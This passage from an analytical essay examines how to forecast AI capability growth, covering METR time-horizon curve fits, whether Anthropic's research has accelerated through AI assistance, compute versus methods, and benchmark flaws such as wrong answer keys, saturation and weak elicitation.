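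The power-law formula allows growth slower or faster than exponential, and the fit came out faster, which is a slight sign of acceleration. Moss concludes that the data do not support growth slower than exponential, at least within that formula. The saturating curve still fits about as well, because it can follow the other curves up to the last data point and flatten afterwards.

METR prefers the exponential partly for reasons that predate these data. For AI models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line, which adds the same number of hours each month, or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. (METR calls the straight line "linear", whereas Moss uses "linear" for METR's exponential.) METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data would give very different ceilings.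 The second reason means that nobody can estimate the ceiling from such data, but a ceiling could still exist.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the four shapes would fit the earlier trend poorly. Kwa guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be the linear shape and a power law slightly faster than linear. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the full data. Their scores differed by at most about 3 points, even less than before, so the longer history did not help distinguish them.

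The refit did show that all four smooth shapes fit poorly around a visible kink in the full trend, at about the point where the newer data begin. Moss suggests that two straight lines, joined at about the release of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, would look better than one, but did not fit them because the computations take so long. Moss also prefers to leave the early data out of forecasts. That makes sense if the process changed in 2024, because the old pace would then be a poor guide to the new one, but it also removes the observations that could show whether the pace changes.

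GPT-6 Astra provides a first test on later data. Moss's dates imply a horizon of about 15 hours under the linear shape and about 25 under the quadratic in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already out. Its reported horizon of a work week is closer to the quadratic figure. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests a typical error of about one doubling for a single AI model, and with errors of that size the new result favours the quadratic by only about 2 to 1. Even that ratio may overstate the support for the quadratic, because the best AI models tend to lie above the average trend and because METR changed the tasks.

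There is a clearer test for the saturating shape. In Moss's fit of that shape, the horizon almost never reaches one month (730 hours). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would pass that length in early 2028, which would refute this version of the ceiling. A ceiling at a horizon of several years would still fit the data.

### What the vertical axis measures

Moss's four shapes describe an ability that nobody observes directly. If the log-odds of success are α − βθ, where α is the AI model's ability and θ is the task's difficulty, then adding the same amount to every α and every βθ changes no prediction, so the zero point of the ability scale is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too. A linear trend in ability stays linear when the zero point or unit changes.

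A forecaster can also relabel the scale more drastically, by replacing α with A = 2^α. The log-odds become log₂ A − βθ, and every possible result keeps the same probability. If α rises by one unit a year, A doubles every year. "Ability is growing linearly" and "ability is growing exponentially" can therefore describe the same AI models, and no test results could distinguish them.

The time a task takes humans is measured in fixed units, but a model's time horizon still depends on how task length converts to difficulty for the model. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two.

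Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve f that is the same for all AI models:

log-odds = α − β f(log₂ t).

On METR's 228 tasks, f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

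A simplified example shows the effect on a trend. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except that going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only one unit in total. Suppose also that an AI developer's models gain one unit of ability every six months.

| Month | Ability | Time horizon | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | |
| 6 | 1 | 2 minutes | 2-fold |
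| 12 | 2 | 30 minutes | 15-fold |
| 18 | 3 | 1 hour | 2-fold |
| 24 | 4 | 2 hours | 2-fold |

A forecaster who saw only the horizons would conclude that the doubling time fell from six months to about a month and a half, then rose again. They might look for a breakthrough in the second half of the first year, even though nothing unusual happened to the AI models then. If the data ended at month 12, an accelerating curve would fit them better than an exponential.

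METR's plot shows little of this spurt, because its formula fits a straight line through the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their flexible fit to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR's plot may therefore be a good graph of ability, but with some of the minutes on its axis mislabelled. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

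To check that the flat stretch was not just an effect of extra flexibility, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks and predicted the results on them. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the history of the trend more than its latest value. Moss examined the same relationship and thought a straight line fit decently, though difficulties varied widely around it.

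Nguyen and Fithian's baseline was already an improvement on METR's original formula. Alexander Barry, working for METR, gave all AI models the same slope β instead of estimating one for each, and this predicted left-out results better. Barry also tried a separate flexible curve for each AI model, but this did no better than the common slope, probably because each curve had far less data than the single curve Nguyen and Fithian estimated from all the AI models together.

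The history of the 2-to-30-minute range matters for forecasts mainly because the conversion between task length and difficulty is unknown for longer tasks. METR's 228 tasks went up to only about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer ones should follow the same relationship. Ability is now rising fast enough to double the horizon every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon beyond a work week would double every 1.8 months if each further doubling added half as much difficulty as before, or every 7.2 months if it added twice as much.

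Getting from 40 hours to 125 working years, or 250,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in October 2028 with the easier conversion, about September 2030 with the present one and June 2034 with the harder one. All three conversions agree on every task up to a work week, and ability improves at a constant rate in each. Testing more AI models on the same tasks would not help to choose between the conversions, but testing them on tasks that last several hundred hours would.

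### Errors in the human times

The spread of difficulty among tasks of equal length also affects forecasts that require more than 50% reliability. An 80% horizon can require 80% success either on a task of average difficulty for its length (the typical version) or on a randomly chosen task of that length (the marginal version). If an AI model has a 99% chance on an easy task, 80% on an average one and 30% on a hard one, its typical rate is 80% but its marginal rate is about 70%. At 50% the two versions agree in Moss's analysis, because easy and hard tasks balance out.

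Moss found roughly a factor of ten between the typical and marginal horizons at 80% success, and at first argued that METR reports the typical one. Kwa replied that METR's method comes closer to measuring the marginal horizon, since each point on its curve averages over all tasks of that length. For one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss put the typical horizon at about 110 minutes and the marginal one at about 5, with METR's figure of 42 in between. Moss accepted that METR's method doesn't measure the typical horizon but doubted that it measures the marginal one either.

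A statistician who works with METR had built a similar analysis, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement with Moss probably comes from the tasks that have only estimated human times. These estimates can be far off, and Moss's fit treats their errors as real variation in difficulty. The statistician recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

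Moss's summary says the choice of definition moves the forecasts by no more than about a year. That is true of the quadratic shape, but under the linear shape the date for an 80% horizon of 125 years moves by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examined how much errors in the human times affect METR's results. It allowed for the small number of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

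The doubling time is so stable because it depends only on ratios between horizons. If METR's human times were all too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon would be too short by the same factor. Correcting the error would move the line on the logarithmic plot up without changing its slope. At the current pace, this would mean that models reached each horizon a little over four months earlier than METR estimated.

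An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible source, which the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks. Suppose that each doubling of recorded time is really a 2.2-fold increase for a person of fixed skill. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then be about 3.2 months. The error could also grow too slowly to show up in any one year's results.

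### Human parity and an unlimited horizon

One argument for acceleration does not rely on the fit. It assumes that AI models will one day do everything at least as well as people, however long the task. If people can complete tasks of any length, such a model's success rate would stay above 50% at every length, and its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential is finite on every date, so if AI models reach full parity on a particular date, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially before then.

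Doublings could also plausibly become easier. A person who can manage a project for a year probably has most of the skills needed to manage one for two years, such as planning, keeping records and recovering from mistakes. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require more new skills.

The choice of success curve can rule out an infinite horizon whatever the data. Barry's version uses a common slope β above zero, so success falls towards zero on long enough tasks for any AI model with finite ability, and its horizon must be finite. METR's original formula allows an infinite horizon because each AI model has its own β, and t₅₀ = 2^(α/β) grows without limit as β approaches zero with α positive. The common slope gives better predictions on tasks of up to 30 hours, which is a good reason to use it there but weak evidence about tasks that take years.

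The weak point of the parity argument is its assumption that people usually succeed at long tasks. People fail at them too, and METR's human times come only from successful attempts. If professionals complete fewer than half of the tasks above some length, an AI model that matches them exactly will also fail most of those tasks, and its horizon will be finite. An infinite horizon would then require the model to outperform the professionals.

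Even if the conclusion is right, it leaves open when the acceleration starts. The horizon could grow exponentially until it reached ten years and only then accelerate. Moss tried a formula in which the horizon becomes infinite on a specific date, and the data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start. The argument therefore rules out an exponential that continues to full parity, but gives no reason to prefer an accelerating curve for the next two years.

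The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, represents this uncertainty with a single parameter in its AI Futures model. The doubling-difficulty growth factor, d, measures how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the previous one. A value of 1 means exponential growth if the inputs to AI progress keep growing steadily. A value of 0.9 means each doubling is 10% easier than the last. Moss took the 125-year target from this model, which uses it as a requirement for an AI system that can automate coding.

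A short calculation shows how strongly the date depends on d. If the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months,

or simply nT when d = 1. If d is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − d) months. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, with T = 3.6 and 12.6 doublings to go. The full model also includes growth in computing and the effect of AI on AI research, so its own dates differ from these.

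| Growth factor d | Horizon reaches 125 working years | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | November 2033 | Never |
| 1 | September 2030 | Never |
| 0.95 | September 2029 | November 2032 |
| 0.9 | February 2029 | November 2029 |
| 0.8 | April 2028 | May 2028 |

Lowering d from 1.1 to 0.9 brings the date forward by almost five years, with today's horizon and doubling time held fixed. The effect of changing d would be much harder to see over the next year. The horizon would reach about 400 hours by November 2027 with d = 1, and about 470 hours with d = 0.95. That gap is less than a quarter of a doubling, well within the error for a single AI model.

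The past record gives some information about d, but an abrupt change of pace can look like a gradual one. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, so the horizon doubled about nine times between that model's release in March 2023 and September 2026. One explanation is that the first doubling took 5.5 months and each later one took 4.5% less time than the one before, which makes d about 0.955. Another is that the doubling time was seven months until o1 came out in September 2024 and 3.6 months from then on, with d equal to 1 except at that break. Under both explanations, the horizon reaches a work week after 42 months, with a doubling time of 3.6 months at the end.

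From there, the horizon reaches 125 working years in about three years under the first explanation and nearly four under the second. For past dates, the two differ most in September 2024, when the first gives a horizon of about 44 minutes and the second about 24. Results from several AI models of that time could in principle distinguish them, but much of the evidence would come from tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the range where human time is least informative about difficulty.

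## A one-time jump or a lasting change of pace

AI capabilities can also rise above an old trend without a lasting change of pace. A new training technique might bring a one-time gain, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. For months, the data may fit a one-time gain and a lasting speedup about equally well.

Suppose the logarithm of some ability has been rising at a constant rate. It then either jumps by J and continues at the old rate, or starts rising by an extra d per month with no jump. After t months, it is J above the old trend in the first case and d × t above it in the second. The two are equal when t = J/d, which is month 5 if J = 0.5 and d = 0.1 on a log₁₀ scale.

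| Months since the change | Jump (multiple of old trend) | New slope (multiple of old trend) | New slope ÷ jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 32 | 10 |

Forecasters cannot distinguish the two explanations using an AI model released around month 5, however precisely testers measure it. With a typical error of one doubling, a result from month 10 would favour the true explanation by only about 4 to 1. Releases from the first weeks would help about as much, if there were any and if the forecaster knew when the change began. In practice, the forecaster must also estimate J and d from the same few releases. If only one release is above the old trend, some jump and some slope will each fit it exactly.

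A trend can also jump and speed up at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to early data and checking its predictions against later data. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another to all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

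### Cotra's January 2026 forecast

By 5 March, Cotra had given up the January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The main new evidence was METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about double the six hours that the old pace implied.

What to expect next depended on how one read that doubling relative to the old trend:

| Reading of the 12-hour estimate | September 2026 | December 2026 |
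|---|---|---|
| Jump, then doubling every 7 months | 24 hours | 32 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 46 hours | 82 hours |
| Pace from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 continues (doubling every 1.9 months) | about 150 hours | about 460 hours |

METR's November update reported a work-week horizon, which is closest to the middle row. The January forecast was too low, but the revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks somewhat high.

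On its own, the 12-hour estimate was weak evidence of any change, because its confidence interval reached down to 5.3 hours, below the old trend. Cotra had other reasons for the revision. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Cotra also suggested that a faster pace might last because most projects that take a person months can be split into shorter pieces, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep much larger projects going. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

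### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether an AI model can exploit a known flaw in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

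The jump J equals seven months of ordinary progress. If the pace had doubled instead, AI models would gain one extra month of ordinary progress every month, so d would be 1 and the lead would reach seven months after seven months. A seven-month lead in April 2026 therefore fits either a jump that month or a doubling of pace in September 2025. By April 2027, the lead would still be seven months if there had been a jump, but 19 months if the pace had doubled.

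Anthropic's next model of this class, Claude Mythos 5, came out two months later and was modestly better. We would expect two months' worth of ordinary progress in that time if there had only been a one-time jump, and four months' worth if the pace had doubled. That difference is much too small to detect with an interval ten months wide.

The size of the jump also depends on which version testers used. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partner organisations received in April was much stronger. The two companies' models were already near the maximum score on several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, which is consistent with either a one-time jump or a lasting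 change of pace.

The evidence on finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, doesn't separate the model's ability from the amount spent on the search. At 21 organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget and code.

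### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had more evidence when it investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gave METR internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI.

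The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models that METR could include rule this out, because progress after the jump was faster than the old pace. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, though METR's range for the overall change of pace is wide, at about 1.3 to 3 times.

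A jump combined with a smaller change of pace is harder to reject. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. If the slope changes ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for the new model to affect research, it becomes 1.69 times as steep. The recent trend without a jump is about 29 points a year, so the old pace was about 15. Over the next year, a jump alone would predict a gain of 15 points, a jump plus the new slope about 25, and a change of slope alone 29. The last two differ by only about seven weeks of progress at the faster pace.

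This small difference could determine whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that "dramatically accelerated progress" must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that AI's contribution to research must be a plausible cause. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably met both conditions. But the more of the past year's gain someone counts as a one-time jump, the further the lasting change of pace falls short of the required doubling.

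Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup were also close to a factor of two. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

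Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so the public cannot see the full list of rival explanations.

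METR's judgement still deserves weight because METR saw the evidence and takes no payment for its evaluations. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### Growth in compute and growth in methods

Even an exact measurement of the new pace would leave its cause open. Developers use more compute every year and also improve their training methods. In a simple model, each contributes separately to the logarithm of ability:

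yearly gain in log ability = compute's contribution + methods' contribution.

A plot of ability against release dates shows only the combined effect of compute and methods. Suppose ability grows tenfold a year, a gain of 1 on a log₁₀ scale, and a chip shortage then halves compute's growth in log terms, for example from fourfold a year to twofold. Methods keep improving as before.

| Share of past growth due to compute | New yearly gain (log₁₀) | New growth per year | Growth over two years |
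|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Half | 0.75 | 5.6-fold | 32-fold |
| None | 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The past is identical in all three rows. The growth shown in the middle row may also be too high, because researchers need compute to test new methods. If the shortage also halved the pace at which methods improve, growth would fall to 3.2-fold, regardless of how much of the original growth came from compute.

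Matching growth rates are poor evidence about these shares. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and others that training compute and time horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year, which might suggest that horizons grow in proportion to compute. But time horizons and AI companies' revenue have both recently grown about tenfold a year, and that isn't evidence that revenue makes a model better at long tasks. It is more informative when one growth rate changes and the other doesn't. Horizon growth sped up in 2024 without a matching rise in the growth of compute, so total compute cannot explain the whole trend.

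According to dprkay, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Yet Mythos Preview is much better than Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model of the time. If better methods explained the gap, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too, unless Anthropic gave it unusually little compute. A large training run could explain a jump at Mythos Preview even if faster growth in compute does not explain the steeper trend.

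### A temporary boost from reinforcement learning

One explanation for the acceleration of 2024, the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning, implies that the acceleration will end. Reinforcement learning used to take a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase its compute much faster than their total. Suppose the total grows fourfold a year. Raising reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 10% in one year multiplies its compute by 40, and raising it from 10% to 50% the next year multiplies its compute by 20. After that, the share can at most double, and then reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total.

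The boost would end at that point, but the gains would remain, so a temporary change of slope would look like a jump in hindsight. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make horizons about ten times as long as otherwise, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old pace.

The article predicted that the slowdown would begin in 2026 and that the old pace would fully return in 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is evidence against a slowdown beginning that year, but the prediction for 2027 could still prove correct. One reader of the article saw a possible slowdown in the 80% horizon, which seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. The 50% horizon did not show this change, and the author preferred to wait for more models.

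The 2024 data do not identify reinforcement learning as the cause either. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers also began using more compute to run their models and training them to reason in text. The measures that accelerated mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. That pattern would be expected if reinforcement learning was the cause, but companies' choice to concentrate on those subjects could also explain it.

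*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) applies the argument to METR's findings about Anthropic. In 2024, the pace of progress roughly doubled for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and its models then overtook OpenAI's. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could come from the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time.

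On this view, Anthropic's pace should fall once reinforcement learning takes up much of its compute. Steady growth in total compute would not refute the idea, because reinforcement learning's share could rise within that total. METR, unlike outsiders, could check this because it had compute figures for the different kinds of training.

A combined trend can accelerate when the leading company changes, even if no company's own growth accelerates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's revenue, which had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's, which had been growing about tenfold. As Anthropic's share grew, growth in the leading companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. If each company kept growing at a steady rate, combined growth would rise towards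 tenfold a year and level off.

### AI speeding up its own development

The rival explanation is that AI systems now do enough research to speed up their own improvement. Cotra reports that METR thinks automation probably explains the large majority of why progress at Anthropic is still fast, whatever started the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so faster research speeds up only one of the two factors. Research in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, making researchers r times as productive speeds up the improvement of methods by √r. If methods used to provide a share s of progress and compute grows as before, then

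new pace ÷ old pace = (1 − s) + s√r.

| Speed-up of researchers, r | Pace if s = 1/2 | Pace if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

Doubling overall progress therefore requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra roughly estimates a factor of ten, partly because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of 12-fold, but people can easily misjudge how much faster a tool makes them.

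Data on code output support a smaller effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimates that the increase implies researchers work more than twice as fast, if the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. In the table, doubling researchers' speed would raise the overall pace by only 20% to 30%, so code output alone is far from establishing that the overall pace has doubled.

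*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers used far more AI and wrote far more code in 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too, since OpenAI's models were not far behind. Better-chosen experiments could still speed up research, so this levelling off is only moderate evidence against a large effect.

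OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling about seven times faster in February 2026, but there is an ordinary explanation for that too. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of human research in one model and used its spare compute for several larger runs. A series of jumps in quick succession looks like a steeper trend. If the gains since February 2026 include two years of delayed progress, it makes sense to average from February 2024 to November 2026. The rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated then give an average fall of about 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times the earlier rate rather than seven times.

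If ideas become harder to find, a fixed speed-up of researchers would raise the pace of progress only temporarily, leaving a lasting gain in the level of capability much like a one-time jump. For the pace to stay high, AI's contribution has to keep growing, and if it grows fast enough, the pace will rise further. AI's contribution could also grow while the boost from reinforcement learning fades. The two changes could cancel out and leave a straight line, even though future progress would be very different than if neither had changed.

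### Data that would separate the causes

A developer could separate compute from methods by training with old methods at the new scale and with new methods at the old scale. Here is an invented example, with each model's gain over the original on a log₁₀ scale:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 0 | 0.4 |
| New methods | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The total gain is tenfold, or 1.0 order of magnitude. The extra compute contributes 0.4 with the old methods but 0.7 with the new ones, because some of the new methods work better at scale, so compute has no single true percentage share of the gain. A forecaster estimating the effect of a chip shortage should use 0.7, since future models will use the new methods. The developer can find that figure with only the cheaper test, new methods at the old scale, because it already has the model with new methods and new compute (1.0 − 0.3 =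 0.7). It needs the more expensive run, old methods at the new scale, only to measure how much the effects of methods and compute depend on each other. Cotra's calculation uses assumed shares instead of such experiments.

Disclosing training inputs would also help, especially the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments. The loss curves that Pachocki and Kaplan published are a start. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a boost from reinforcement learning should raise benchmark scores without bending the loss curve. OpenAI's curve did bend, so giving reinforcement learning a larger share of compute cannot directly explain the company's recent progress in pretraining.

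A change in release timing can look like a jump in capabilities. If a developer cuts the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to three, its public models will appear three months ahead of trend. Dated internal checkpoints avoid this problem. In December 2026, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an internal Anthropic model had an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the best public one. A commenter considered this on trend, since the recent pace would have led to about 185 by mid-November. The gap of 6.9 points equals about three months of progress at the recent pace or five and a half at the old one, so an exact date for the internal model would make its score much more informative.

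None of these measurements would show whether people or AI systems found the better methods. A developer could test that by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without its newest models. The timing of past gains is a weaker test, since AI can speed up progress only after researchers have learned to use it and trained a new model with the results. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to show up than improvements to later training. Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so if AI caused it from the start, the AI responsible must have been Claude Opus 4.5 or earlier models.

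## When a score misstates what the AI model can do

Scores track ability over time only if the test keeps measuring the same thing. Scores can stop rising because AI models have stopped improving, because the test has no harder questions, because its answer key contains errors, or because testers don't know how to get the models' best work. Scores can rise because of greater general ability, answers that leaked into the training text, or training on that particular kind of task.

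### False ceilings

About 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, contain errors, so an AI model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Scores over time look like a logistic curve levelling off near that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

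Suppose that 8% of a test's answer keys are wrong and that a model which works out the right answer never matches a wrong key. A model that can solve a share q of the questions then scores about 0.92 × q:

| Questions the AI model can solve | Score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 82.8% |
| 95% | 87.4% |
| 99% | 91.1% |
| 100% | 92.0% |

When the answer key contains errors, raising an AI model's true accuracy from 95% to 99% cuts its mistakes to a fifth but adds less than four points to its measured score. Going from 99% to 100% adds 0.9 points, which is about the standard error on a test with 1,000 questions. A forecaster who saw only the scores would see the same flat line if the answer key were perfect and AI models could not solve the last 8% of the questions.

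Answers to individual questions can show which explanation is right. If the keys are wrong, strong AI models from different developers should miss the same questions, often with the same answer, and experts who recheck those questions should agree with the models' answers. A score above the false ceiling can be a sign that a model has seen the keys. On this test, a model that scored 96% would have to match at least half of the wrong keys, which would be hard to explain otherwise.

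Faulty tasks can also distort scores that are well below the ceiling. A Princeton leaderboard lists two versions of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of AI agents in customer service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original version and 71.8% on one labeled "clean", which presumably leaves out or repairs faulty tasks. The next generation, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scores 58.8% on the original, so the newer model gained far less (6 points) than the older one did from the change of test (19 points). A forecaster who plotted Gemini 3.0 Pro's original score next to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.1% on the clean version would see a jump of 23 points, much of it probably due to the change of test.

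### The short useful life of a benchmark

Even a flawless test is informative only while the best AI models can solve some of its problems but not all. In July 2025, Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, and the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

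If the log-odds of success rose at a steady rate over those 14 months, the best score was between 10% and 90% for only about nine months, and between 20% and 80% for about six. Before that period, there were too few successes to measure a trend. After it, an AI model that had stopped improving would score close to 100%, and so would one that made a tenth as many mistakes. A developer that releases a major model every three months would get about three useful points on the curve.

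Forecasters therefore can't extrapolate most benchmarks very far. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that nobody can forecast the scores of much later AI models on tests hard enough to challenge them, because those tests don't exist yet.

METR's time horizon covers a wider range of difficulty, but it also saturates, and its estimates then become very uncertain. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or to 20. Longer tasks help, but one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Lee also doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers with several weeks to spare.

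### Ability that testers miss

Weak elicitation keeps scores low or flat until someone finds better prompts, tools or settings, and then scores jump. On a plot by release date, the jump appears at the first AI model tested with these improvements, so it looks like progress in that model. OpenAI reports that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, without any change to the model. One setting keeps the model's earlier reasoning available at later steps, and the other condenses a long history so the model can keep working. A tester who left both off would have underestimated the model. Allowing more attempts can also remove an apparent ceiling, as it did for the mathematics problems that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues studied.

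Help from a person can reveal a larger gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use AI agents. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Counting only the unassisted successes would have cut the success rate for these tasks by more than half.

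This figure is an upper estimate of what better elicitation could add, since the researchers probably contributed knowledge that the agents lacked, and some agents would have succeeded without the help. But the assisted rate may be the relevant one for estimating danger, because an attacker can also help an agent that gets stuck.

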